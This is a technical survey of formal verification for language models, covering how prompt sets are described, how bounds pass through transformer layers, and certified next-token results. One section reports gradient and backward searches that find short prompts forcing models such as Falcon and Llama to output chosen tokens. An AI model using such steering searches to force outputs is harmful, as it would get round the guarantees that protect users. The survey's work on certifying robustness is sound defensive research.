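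### What is left to ask

For greedy decoding, a useful analysis checks whether every prompt in some set X leads to a text with the property. X must exclude some prompts, because the set of all prompts includes requests to copy any given sentence, and a model that follows such requests will write whatever the prompt supplies. A guarantee is more plausible for a restricted set, such as all rewordings of one question, and the analysis then needs an exact description of that set.

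Under full sampling, the probability of a violation remains an open question even for a single prompt. Suppose the property forbids one particular token. With V = 50,000 and D = 20, the floor and the ceiling put the probability that the model writes this token first between 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.9999. Both bounds are sound for every prompt, but the interval is too wide to help anyone decide whether the model is safe to use. To narrow it, an analysis has to use the probabilities the model assigns after that specific prompt.

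## Describing a set of prompts

A law may require a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when someone asks. To prove that it always does, an analysis needs a description of every prompt that asks this question, and the question can be phrased in almost unlimited ways. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of 6,800 queries on this theme, of which 2,720 call for disclosure and another 680 might.

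Most verifiers for neural networks come from work on images, where a set of inputs is easy to describe. An image is a list of brightness values, and changing each value by at most 1% gives another image that looks the same to a person. One interval per pixel describes all of these images at once, and every point in the resulting box is an image. Text has no equivalent of a 1% change, because no token lies halfway between "film" and "movie". The network turns each token into a vector, so an analysis can draw a box around vectors, but almost no point in that box is the vector of a token.

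There are four common ways to describe a set of prompts:

| Description | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" | the listed prompts and nothing else |
| Word substitutions | a 20-word question with 8 synonyms for each word | every combination of the allowed words |
| Embedding region | all vectors within 0.002 of a prompt's token vectors | infinitely many points, often only one of them a prompt |
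| All prompts up to a length | every sequence of at most 20 tokens | everything, including requests to copy a given text |

If the prompts are listed explicitly and decoding is greedy, running the model once on each prompt shows every output it can give for them, but the result doesn't cover a phrasing that isn't on the list.

### Word substitutions and their boxes

A substitution rule gives each word of a prompt a set of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. If a prompt has 20 words and each has eight synonyms, there are nine choices per position, so the rule describes 9²⁰ prompts, or about 10¹⁹. At a million prompts per second, running them all would take almost 400,000 years.

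A box covers them all at once. Write S_i for the words allowed at position i and φ(w) for the vector of word w. For each coordinate j of the vector, the analysis stores the smallest and largest values that any allowed word has:

```
lower end:   ℓ_ij = min { φ(w)_j : w in S_i }
upper end:   u_ij = max { φ(w)_j : w in S_i }
```

With vectors of 300 numbers, 20 positions need 12,000 interval ends in place of 10¹⁹ prompts. Placing the boxes for the 20 positions side by side adds no error of its own, because the rule already allows every combination of words. The error arises within each position. Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates and that three words are allowed:

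```
film = (1, 2)     movie = (2, 3)     picture = (3, 4)
box:  first coordinate in [1, 3], second coordinate in [2, 4]
```

The box also contains (3, 2), which isn't the vector of any word, and it may contain the vector of a word outside the set, even one with the opposite meaning. If the network computes the second coordinate minus the first, the result is 1 for all three words but ranges from −1 to 3 over the box. An analysis that starts from the box therefore can't prove that the result is positive.

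A change of coordinates can remove this error. If the analysis computes the difference and the sum of each word's two coordinates before drawing the box, the difference lies in [1, 1] and the sum in [3, 7]. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) learned such a transformation during training by adding a layer on top of fixed word vectors and drawing the boxes after it. They measured certified accuracy, which is the share of examples for which an analysis proves that the model gives the right answer under every allowed substitution. Without the layer, or with boxes drawn before it, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

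### Certified classifiers in 2019

Jia and colleagues worked with classifiers, which output a label instead of text. One task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They took up to eight replacements for each word from its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, then used a language model to filter out replacements that made a sentence implausible. The median review had 10³¹ variants. Small changes could make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. One labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

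Giving all synonyms the same vector would make a classifier immune to these changes. But near-synonyms form chains, and when Jia and colleagues merged each chain into a single group, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Instead they trained the networks to keep the final interval narrow when a box passes through the layers. For the best network on reviews, the analysis proved that the answer stays right under every substitution for 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. The network stayed correct on 75.0% when a search looked for harmful substitutions, so the true figure lies between these two numbers. For the same type of network with ordinary training, the two numbers were 0.1% and 7.9%. Adding random variants to the training data raised them to 0.3% and 35.2%, so the true figure could lie anywhere in that wide range. The analysis took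 five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the search took over three hours.

The special training reduced accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on unchanged sentences fell from 83% to 79%. Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, so the substitution rule may put inputs in the set for which the original answer is wrong.

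A group led by a researcher named Huang (not the group that wrote the 2023 survey) also published an interval method in 2019. According to Casadio and colleagues, it covered changed characters as well as changed words, and was tested on news and film reviews using convolutional networks with about 100,000 parameters. The method started from a convex hull, which fits more tightly than a box. In the example above, the hull of the three words is a line segment on which the difference is always 1, so the false alarm disappears.

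The networks in both papers were tiny by current standards. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) handles BERT, a transformer with about a hundred million parameters, by dropping the box. It replaces words at random many times, runs the classifier on each variant and combines the answers. It then uses the statistics of these answers to certify that no allowed substitution changes the combined answer. The method requires only the model's outputs, and every input it tests is made of real words. But the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the combined classifier, not to a single run of BERT.

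Substitution boxes are also difficult to extend to text generators because a synonym may have more tokens than the word it replaces, which shifts every later token. The boxes then no longer line up, so an analysis must either allow only synonyms with the same number of tokens as the original word or treat each pattern of lengths separately. Inserting or deleting words causes the same problem. Jia and colleagues exclude both from their rule, and they left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for models that write text, such as translation systems.

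### Regions that contain few sentences

A set of prompts can also be described as a region in the space of vectors, which requires no list of synonyms. The simplest region is a cube, which allows each coordinate to move by at most a fixed radius. Casadio and colleagues tested how many real sentences such regions contain. They turned each query into a single vector of 30 numbers, then trained a small network to recognise queries that call for disclosure and a second network to recognise medical questions, which a chatbot may have to decline.

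They then drew regions around the training sentences. They measured the share of regions in which a verifier could prove that every point gets the right label, and the share of new sentences that fall inside at least one region. They made the new sentences by editing the training sentences, for example by swapping letters, repeating words or rephrasing. The results below come from ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation.

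| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Boxes around edited sentences | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes gave the best proof results, but for the medical questions they contained only ten of 11,209 new sentences. A proof covers all of the infinitely many points in a cube, but hardly any of those points corresponds to a sentence that someone might type. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

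The last row shows their remedy, which they call semantic subspaces. They take one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", make several edited versions of it, and draw the smallest box around their vectors. Before drawing it, they rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the data vary most, which makes the box smaller. For the robot queries, these boxes have about the same volume as the cubes of radius 0.05 but contain more new sentences. Marabou, a slower verifier that is exact for this type of network, verified 11.7% of these boxes and 1.8% of the cubes. For the medical questions, it verified 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the cubes.

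These results are weaker than they look. The coverage figures count every region, including those where the proof failed, so the share of new sentences with a guarantee may be much lower than 47.7%. Some of the new sentences also come from the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes, which favours the boxes over the cubes. Finally, the proofs cover only the small network, not the separate transformer that turns sentences into vectors.

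A region can also contain sentences that don't mean the same thing as the ones it is meant to cover. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If both vectors lie in one region, proving that the network treats the whole region alike proves that it handles at least one of these sentences wrongly. People can't easily check for this because they can't turn an arbitrary vector back into a sentence and read it.

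### Radii smaller than any token swap

In a language model, each token has its own vector, so the gap is easier to measure. A cube around a prompt's token vectors contains a second prompt only if the cube reaches another token's vector. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the distance from each token to its nearest neighbor in BERT-tiny, a small transformer with 30,522 tokens. The distance between two tokens is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median distance is 0.106, and the smallest is 0.030. The tested radii, 0.001 and 0.002, are 3–7% of the smallest distance and 1–2% of the median.

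Every cube of that size around a BERT-tiny prompt therefore contains exactly one prompt, the original. Running the model once on this prompt shows what it does there, and the certificate covers no other wording. The paper acknowledges that its radii do not target word substitutions. They suit settings where someone feeds vectors directly to the network. In prompt tuning, for example, developers train input vectors that need not match any tokens. The paper also uses a radius of 0.002 for its next-token tests on GPT-2, but the percentages may not hold there because the spacing between token vectors differs from model to model.

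Larger cubes are a poor solution. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 coordinates, so raising the radius from 0.002 to 0.106 multiplies the volume of the cube at each position by about 10²²⁰, and for half of the tokens the larger cube still doesn't reach a neighbour.

The paper also tries a region built from real sentences. It takes five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, writes x_t⁽ⁱ⁾ for the vector of paraphrase i at position t and m_t for the average of the five, and allows

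```
m_t + Σ_i α_i · (x_t⁽ⁱ⁾ − m_t)        with each α_i between −1 and 1
```

Setting one α to 1 and the others to 0 gives one of the paraphrases exactly. The same five factors apply at every position, so the words of a paraphrase change together, whereas separate boxes would also allow every mixture of words from different paraphrases. The region is up to 3,500 times as wide as the small cubes. For three such sets, the analysis could still prove which token receives the most attention in 43–57% of cases for one attention head of BERT-tiny's first layer, and in 0–57% for the other. An analysis can therefore handle regions that contain several real sentences, but these proofs concern attention in one layer and don't bound the model's output.

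### All prompts up to a length

The remaining option is to allow any prompt. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem in control theory, the study of how inputs can steer a system. Part of the text is fixed, and a user may put up to k tokens of their choice in front of it. An output is reachable if some choice of these tokens makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. The goal is to over-approximate the set of reachable outputs.

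Their theorem gives such a bound for a single attention layer. Before attention weights are rescaled to add up to 1, each is the exponential of a query–key product. Take one position in the fixed text. Let g be the sum of these raw weights over the fixed text, and let y₀ be the layer's output at that position when the user adds nothing. If added token j has raw weight a_j and value vector v_j, the output becomes

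```
y = (g · y₀ + Σ_j a_j v_j) / (g + Σ_j a_j)
```

For y to equal a target y*, the part of the numerator perpendicular to y* must vanish. The added tokens therefore have to cancel g · y₀⊥, where y₀⊥ is the perpendicular part of y₀. If no raw weight exceeds A and no value vector is longer than C, then k tokens can contribute at most k · A · C. The target is out of reach whenever

```
‖y₀⊥‖ > k · A · C / g
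```

With g = 10, A = 2, C = 1 and a perpendicular part of length 1, the right-hand side is 0.2k, so no prompt of four tokens or fewer can reach the target. For prompts of five or more tokens, the theorem doesn't determine whether the target can be reached.

The limits A and C come from the layer's weight matrices and from a maximum length M for the vectors of the added tokens:

```
A = exp(σ_q · σ_k · M · M_x / √d_k)        C = σ_v · M
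```

Each σ is the largest factor by which the query, key or value matrix can stretch a vector. M_x is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text, and d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. In effect, the theorem replaces "any k tokens" with "any k vectors of length at most M". The vectors of length at most M form another embedding region, one large enough to contain every token. Because A is an exponential, the bound can become very loose. If the exponent is 10, A is about 22,000, and the theorem gives no conclusion in the example after even a single added token. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a matrix stretches a few directions far more than the rest.

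Even a tight bound would exclude only one exact output vector of one layer. Many different vectors lead to the same next token, so excluding a token would require excluding all of them. The theorem also leaves out the feed-forward parts and the addition of each update to the original vector. Bhargava and colleagues list extending it to several layers as an open problem. Jiang and Haghtalab's later theorem covers whole transformers, but it excludes no output because it leaves the input vectors unconstrained.

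Bhargava and colleagues studied the reachable set experimentally, by searching for short prompts that make a chosen token the most likely one. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have 7 to 40 billion parameters. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards one token at a time. For longer prompts, they used an algorithm that swaps tokens using gradients. The fixed texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens.

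In 5,000 such passages, the search made the models produce the actual next token over 97% of the time by adding at most ten tokens. For 25 passages, the search also targeted each of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, and it succeeded in at least 85% of cases. When targets were spread evenly from the most to the least likely token, the search reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. Among those it reached, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones, and some of the least likely became the most likely after four or fewer added tokens.

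The search under-approximates the set of reachable tokens, so the other 54% remain undecided. A sound bound that allows any ten tokens in front of these passages must include every token the search found, however precise the analysis is. Most of the prompts that produce those tokens need not be anything a person would write. A guarantee can leave them out only if the description of the prompt set does.

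## Carrying sets of numbers through a transformer

To bound what a model can output on a region of input vectors, an analysis carries the whole region through the network one operation at a time. Each step can add values that never occur in the model, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess tends to grow from layer to layer. How fast it grows depends largely on the abstract domain.

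### Four ways to store a set

Suppose a program computes x − x, where x is a number between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2] because it doesn't track that both operands are the same number. The same problem arises in every layer of a transformer, since each layer computes an update from a vector and then adds the update to that same vector.

A zonotope keeps track of such dependence. It writes each quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

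```
x_i = c_i + g_i1·e₁ + g_i2·e₂ + … + g_im·e_m        with each e_k between −1 and 1
```

In the example, x is e₁, so x − x = e₁ − e₁ = 0. In the three-line program with y = 10 − x, x becomes 5 + 5e₁ and y becomes 5 − 5e₁. Their sum is exactly 10, so the false alarm about division by zero disappears.

Zonotopes handle sums and multiplication by constants exactly, but they have to approximate nonlinear functions. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The zonotope therefore stores x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where the new symbol e₂ covers the error.

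The verifiers CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) store two linear functions for each quantity, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. These need not be parallel. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. To bound an output, the verifier works backwards from it. It replaces each quantity with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. Consider z = ReLU(x) − x/2, whose true range is 0 to 0.5:

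```
intervals:                      −0.5 to 1.5
zonotope:                        0   to 0.5
linear bounds, α = 0 or 1:      −0.5 to 0.5
linear bounds, α = 1/2:          0   to 0.5
```

All of these bounds are sound, but a poor slope makes the lower bound as loose as the interval's. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bound on the final output.

Products are a problem for all three domains. Suppose attention averages two tokens that carry the same value v = e₁, with weights a = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ and 1 − a. The average is v whatever the weights are. But a · v contains the product e₁e₂, which a zonotope can't store. If it replaces the product with a new symbol each time one comes up, the link between the two terms is lost:

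```
zonotope:               (0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃) + (0.5e₁ + 0.25e₄)              −1.5 to 1.5
polynomial zonotope:    (0.5e₁ + 0.25e₁e₂) + (0.5e₁ − 0.25e₁e₂) = e₁      −1 to 1
```

A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of symbols, so the two product terms cancel. This added precision takes more computation. Multiplying two expressions of 100 terms each can give 10,000 terms, and finding the exact range of a polynomial in many symbols is a hard problem. In a long calculation, an analysis occasionally has to merge small terms into new symbols, which again discards some of the dependence.

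### Through one block

A transformer block first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get its query, key and value. Zonotopes and linear bounds lose no precision at this step, but intervals can. If x and y lie in [−1, 1] and a matrix computes x + y and x − y, intervals give [−2, 2] for both results. Together, these ranges form a square with twice the area of the diamond that the possible pairs fill. If a second matrix adds the two results, the true range is [−2, 2] because the sum is 2x, but intervals give [−4, 4].

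The score of a key for a query is an inner product, which in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 products. If only one factor of a product varies, the product is linear, so a linear bound can be exact. If both vary, the product's graph is a saddle, which no plane fits well everywhere. For q and k between −1 and 1, the plane −q − k − 1 is a sound lower bound on qk. It is exact when either factor is −1. At q = k = 1 it gives −3, but the product is 1.

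Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so an uncertainty of 2 in a score becomes a factor of about 7.4 in its exponential. It also divides by the sum over all tokens, which makes every attention weight depend on every score. Wide score intervals loosen the bounds on the weights most when several tokens have similar scores. If the lowest possible score of one token is far above the highest possible score of all the others, its weight stays close to 1 throughout the set.

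The next step multiplies the weights by the values and adds the results. Moving a token can change both its weight and its value. For example, suppose a token has weight 0.5 + 0.2t and value −t, where t lies between −1 and 1. Their product never exceeds 0.3. An analysis that bounds the two factors separately combines the highest weight, 0.7, with the highest value, 1, and gets an upper bound of 0.7.

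Normalisation subtracts the mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the same entries. For the vector (x, 0) with x between 1 and 3, the first entry minus the mean and the standard deviation both equal x/2, so the normalised vector is always (1, −1), apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. Treating the two as independent intervals means dividing [0.5, 1.5] by [0.5, 1.5], which gives [0.33, 3] for the first entry. The cap from normalisation reduces this to [0.33, 1].

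The feed-forward part is easier to bound because the curved function between its two matrices acts on one number at a time, and two straight lines can follow such a function closely over a short interval. Practical verifiers for networks made only of feed-forward layers existed before anyone applied them to transformers.

Products and softmax are worse because several of their inputs vary at once, but researchers disagree about which matters more. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, say transformers are still harder to verify than feed-forward networks because of softmax attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys. Both can be right, because the first claim is about where existing verifiers lose precision, and the second is about what any efficient algorithm can compute.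 Softmax would be easy to bound exactly if the scores could vary independently within their intervals. The hard part is determining which combinations of scores the products can produce.

### The exact bound for softmax

Suppose a verifier has an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient c_j that says how much a unit of attention to token j contributes to the output. Write y_j for the exponentiated score, which lies between L_j and U_j. The verifier needs the smallest possible value of

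```
F = (c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K)
```

In one example, three tokens have coefficients −1, 0 and 2.1, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 2. The goal is to prove that F is positive.

A simple method bounds each attention weight separately. A weight is smallest when its own y is 1 and the others are 2, which gives 1/5 = 0.2. It is largest when its own y is 2 and the others are 1, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. The lowest result these bounds allow is −1 × 0.5 + 2.1 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the proof fails. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't help, because 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already do. But no scores produce these three weights, since the first weight reaches 0.5 only at y = (2, 1, 1), where the third is 0.25.

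Rezazadeh and Davoodi find the true minimum in two steps. They first hold every y fixed except y_i. With A and D for the parts that stay constant, F and its slope are

```
F = (c_i·y_i + A) / (y_i + D)        slope = (c_i·D − A) / (y_i + D)²
```

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on y_i, so F is lowest at one end of the interval for y_i. Applying this to each token in turn shows that F is smallest at a corner of the box. The number of corners doubles with each added token, from eight for three tokens to 2¹²⁸ for 128 tokens.

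The second step removes almost all of these corners. F is a weighted average of the coefficients. Call its minimum ρ. More attention to a token whose coefficient is below ρ lowers the average, so that token must have its highest y. A token whose coefficient is above ρ must have its lowest. With the tokens sorted by coefficient, the best corner puts the first m tokens at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends. This leaves K + 1 candidates, one for each m from 0 to K:

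```
m = 0:    y = (1, 1, 1)    (−1 + 0 + 2.1) / 3 = 0.367
m = 1:    y = (2, 1, 1)    (−2 + 0 + 2.1) / 4 = 0.025
m = 2:    y = (2, 2, 1)    (−2 + 0 + 2.1) / 5 = 0.02
m = 3:    y = (2, 2, 2)    (−2 + 0 + 4.2) / 6 = 0.367
```

The smallest is 0.02, so F is always positive and the property holds.

No sound method given only the coefficients and the score intervals can return a higher bound. The point y = (2, 2, 1) lies within the intervals, and some network with these intervals may produce it. A method with no other information gives the same answer for every such network, so a bound above 0.02 would be false for the network that produces this point. To prove a higher bound, an analysis needs more facts, for example that the first two scores never peak on the same input.

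Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the bound on synthetic attention problems, 600 for each sequence length, with a perturbation size of 0.02. They computed the score intervals with interval arithmetic and tried to prove that a margin stays positive. They compared the exact bound with Wei and colleagues' 2023 softmax bounds. The last two columns give the average lower bound that the exact method proved and the average of the lowest margins that a search found.

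| Tokens | Certified, 2023 bounds | Certified, exact bound | Proved lower bound | Lowest margin found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The fall to zero comes mostly from the test problems, whose real margins shrink towards zero as sequences grow, leaving less room for error. The gap between the last two columns grows only from 0.46 to 0.54, but even with four tokens it is larger than the average margin. Because the method solves the softmax step exactly, the gap must come from the score intervals, the separate bounds on the values, or the search, which may miss the worst input.

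On one very small test problem, 0.048 of the remaining error of 0.205 came from treating the scores as independent, and the other 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the scores.

The exact bound helped more on small image classifiers. These have a single attention block and take MNIST handwritten digits split into 16 or 49 square patches, one per token. The input set contained every image whose pixels each differed from the original by at most 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For telling zeros from ones with 16 tokens, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the exact bound raised this share to 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

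An exact softmax step also doesn't guarantee the best overall result. On a block that adds the attention update back to its input, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of cases at a radius of 0.03, compared with 33.7% for the exact method. At 0.05, the exact method certified more, 16.3% compared with 6.7%. The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but these experiments used rounded arithmetic. A separate check of the softmax step that accounted for rounding found no violations in 361 cases.

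### Better planes for products

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, and work on products began there. The verifier works backwards with linear bounds and bounds each query–key product with one fixed lower plane and one fixed upper plane. For q and k between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −q − k − 1, which drops to −3 at the corner q = k = 1. The models were encoders, transformers that read a whole text and return a label, and the input sets let the vectors of single words move within a small region.

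A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues built DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. Its noise symbols can also have a joint limit, for example on the sum of their squares, which allows it to describe a ball as well as a box. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report that DeepT was notably more efficient than the verifier of Shi and colleagues but did not improve on its verification results. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the 2023 survey.)

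Shi and colleagues had also described a second pair of planes that is just as good on average, and Huang and colleagues observe that any mixture of the two pairs is too. In the example, the second lower plane is q + k − 1, and the mixtures are

```
qk ≥ β(q + k) − 1        for any β between −1 and 1
```

Each of these planes lies exactly 1 below the product when averaged over the square, but this average doesn't determine which plane can prove a given property. If the output is qk alone, β = 0 gives the exact lower bound, −1, while β = −1 gives −3. If a later layer adds q + k, the minimum is still −1, but now β = −1 gives the exact bound, because the linear terms cancel, and β = 0 gives −3.

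The best plane therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. Huang and colleagues give each product its own β and tune them all together to tighten the final bound. They also propose a second family of planes, which are tangent to a curved surface below the product. In the example, this surface is (q + k)²/2 − 1, and its average gap from the product is 2/3 instead of 1. Because the surface curves upwards, every plane tangent to it is also a sound lower bound. With these two methods, they verified 85% of the robustness cases that existing methods could not. The methods' advantage in computing ranges for internal values grew with the depth of the network.

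Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same mixtures by another route. They note that the better of two upper planes U₁ and U₂ at each point can be written with ReLU:

```
min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)
```

This combined surface is tighter than either plane, but it has a crease, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially if a verifier carried all of them through the network. They therefore replace ReLU with its lower line αx, which gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a mixture of the two planes. They either use a quick rule to set α to 0 or 1 or, more slowly, tune each α by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

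The quick rule has a weak basis. It compares the sizes of the largest positive and largest negative values that the ReLU's input can take, and picks the plane that leaves the smaller area of error. But with the paper's formulas, both values always have the same size, the width of the query interval times the width of the key interval, so the result may depend on how the program breaks ties. The equal average gaps in the work of Huang and colleagues also suggest that looking at one product in isolation gives no reason to prefer either plane.

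Liu and colleagues ran their tests on ten classifiers that label short reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers of width 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact encoder with four layers. The verifier let one word's vector move within a region around its original position and searched for the largest radius at which it could prove that the label stays the same. With one layer, the three methods performed similarly. With six layers, the slower version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did, and the quick rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was a factor of about 2.7. On some tasks, however, the quick rule did worse than Shi and colleagues' method.

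Tuning takes much longer. On the six-layer model for film reviews, the slower version took 974 seconds on average to find the largest radius, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. The standard models were easier to analyse than ordinary transformers in one respect, because their normalisation subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. This avoids the division that made the interval for (x, 0) so wide, so the radii don't apply to models with full normalisation. The certified regions, like other embedding regions, may contain few meaningful words besides the original.

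### Bounding a whole head at once

Tuned planes still treat each operation separately, and Ataei proves that no choice of planes can avoid the looseness this causes. The curved part of a calculation is what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation at the original input. For this part, a method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst cases of all operations, even though a single input usually can't reach them all together.

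The difference can be large, for example when bounding the variance inside a normalisation step. Suppose a vector of 768 entries can move by a total distance ρ. Any one entry can account for almost all of that movement, but the entries cannot all do so at once. A method that bounds each squared entry separately counts nearly ρ² for every entry, so its bound on the sum is 767 times the true maximum.

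Ataei's alternative bounds one attention head as a whole. Its variables are the movement of each token's vector and each token's attention weight. It also treats every product of two of these as a separate variable, which makes the scores and the head's output linear. The method then imposes conditions that the true products must satisfy. For instance, the matrix of all products can't have a negative eigenvalue, and the weights must add up to 1. Softmax requires each weight to equal an exponential. The method requires each weight to be at least that exponential, but replaces the exact upper limit with a straight line through two points on the curve. A numerical solver finds the largest output that meets all the conditions.

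As in a polynomial zonotope, the product of a token's weight and its movement stays linked to both factors. Ataei proves that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The head's output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small perturbations.

Solvers return approximate answers, and an approximate maximum can lie below the real one. In a preliminary run, the solver's value was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases. The final method therefore uses the solver's output only to build a separate bound, which is valid even if that output is inexact, and adds an allowance for rounding.

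The tests covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts. For each head, the input set allowed every normalised token vector to move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The output was the head's contribution along one direction at the fifth token. The table gives the median error of each upper bound, divided by the distance the output can actually move.

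| Radius, as a share of the vector's length | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

At a radius of 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the full range over which the output varies. The error of intervals is 19 times that range, so they give almost no information about what the head does. These errors are measured against the worst case found by a search, which appears to be very close to the true worst case.

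Keeping the vector that supplies the query fixed reduces CROWN's error at 1% from 2.17 to 0.113, and the conic method's from 0.098 to 0.022. This supports the view that multiplying a varying query by the keys causes much of the difficulty. The comparison isn't clean, however, because a varying query also lets the attention weights change more. The weights' ranges are about 2.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale Ataei uses.

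A fixed query even allows an exact answer for one head. Write s_j for the score of token j and h_j for its value along the chosen direction. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

```
Σ_j exp(s_j) · (h_j − λ) > 0
```

Each term depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximise the terms one by one and then search for the λ at which the total reaches zero. If the query also varies but has a short list of allowed words, the algorithm repeats this for each word on the list. For a prompt of 20 words with nine choices per position, it needs about 1,500 scores to cover 10¹⁹ prompts, and it needs no box around the words. This works for a head in the first layer, but in later layers the vector at each position depends on words at other positions, so the terms no longer vary independently.

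The conic method's precision also takes much more computing time. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for each case in the table, while the conic method took a median of 22 seconds. At the thirteenth token of a prompt, it needed 382 seconds for a single head. A full pass through GPT-2 small runs 144 heads at every position, and the method doesn't yet connect one block to the next.

Linear bounds can make that connection, but they lose much more precision between blocks than within a single head. In another experiment, Ataei moved one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and measured the effect on a head in the next block, leaving out the linear part of the block's response. According to the theory of separate worst cases, CROWN's bound on the remainder should exceed the true maximum by a median factor of about 140. At the two smaller radii, where the theory applies best, the actual bounds were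 1.3 to 2.3 times as loose as predicted.

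## What has been certified about the next token of trained models

The tightest bounds cover a single attention head, and linear bounds lose most of their precision between one block and the next. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and twelve blocks, all of which affect the next token. The GPT-2 test in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore treats the network as a single function from input vectors to logits, rather than working block by block, and replaces it with a linear approximation around the original prompt.

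### A shortcut across twelve blocks

The slopes of the approximation form the Jacobian, a table whose entry J_ij is the rate at which logit i changes with input coordinate j. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the lead of the top token t over a rival c is at least

```
(z_t − z_c)  −  ε · Σ_j |J_tj − J_cj|  −  R
```

The first term is the lead on the original prompt. The second is the most that the straight-line part can reduce that lead, and R allows for the curvature that a straight line misses. With a lead of 1, a sum of 300 and ε = 0.002, the straight-line part can reduce the lead by at most 0.6, so t stays ahead if R is below 0.4. Changes that raise both logits equally don't reduce the lead, because the formula subtracts one logit's slopes from the other's before adding up the sizes of the differences.

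Slopes for all 50,257 logits would take too long to compute, so the test uses them only for the 20 likeliest tokens. For the other 50,237 it uses the cruder comparison described earlier, based on how far the final internal vector can move. The results for 50 prompts were:

| Radius | Certified | No change found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

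The search tried 2,000 random changes and ten gradient-guided attacks on each prompt. No sound method can certify a prompt on which the search succeeded, so the last column is an upper bound on how many prompts any such method can certify.

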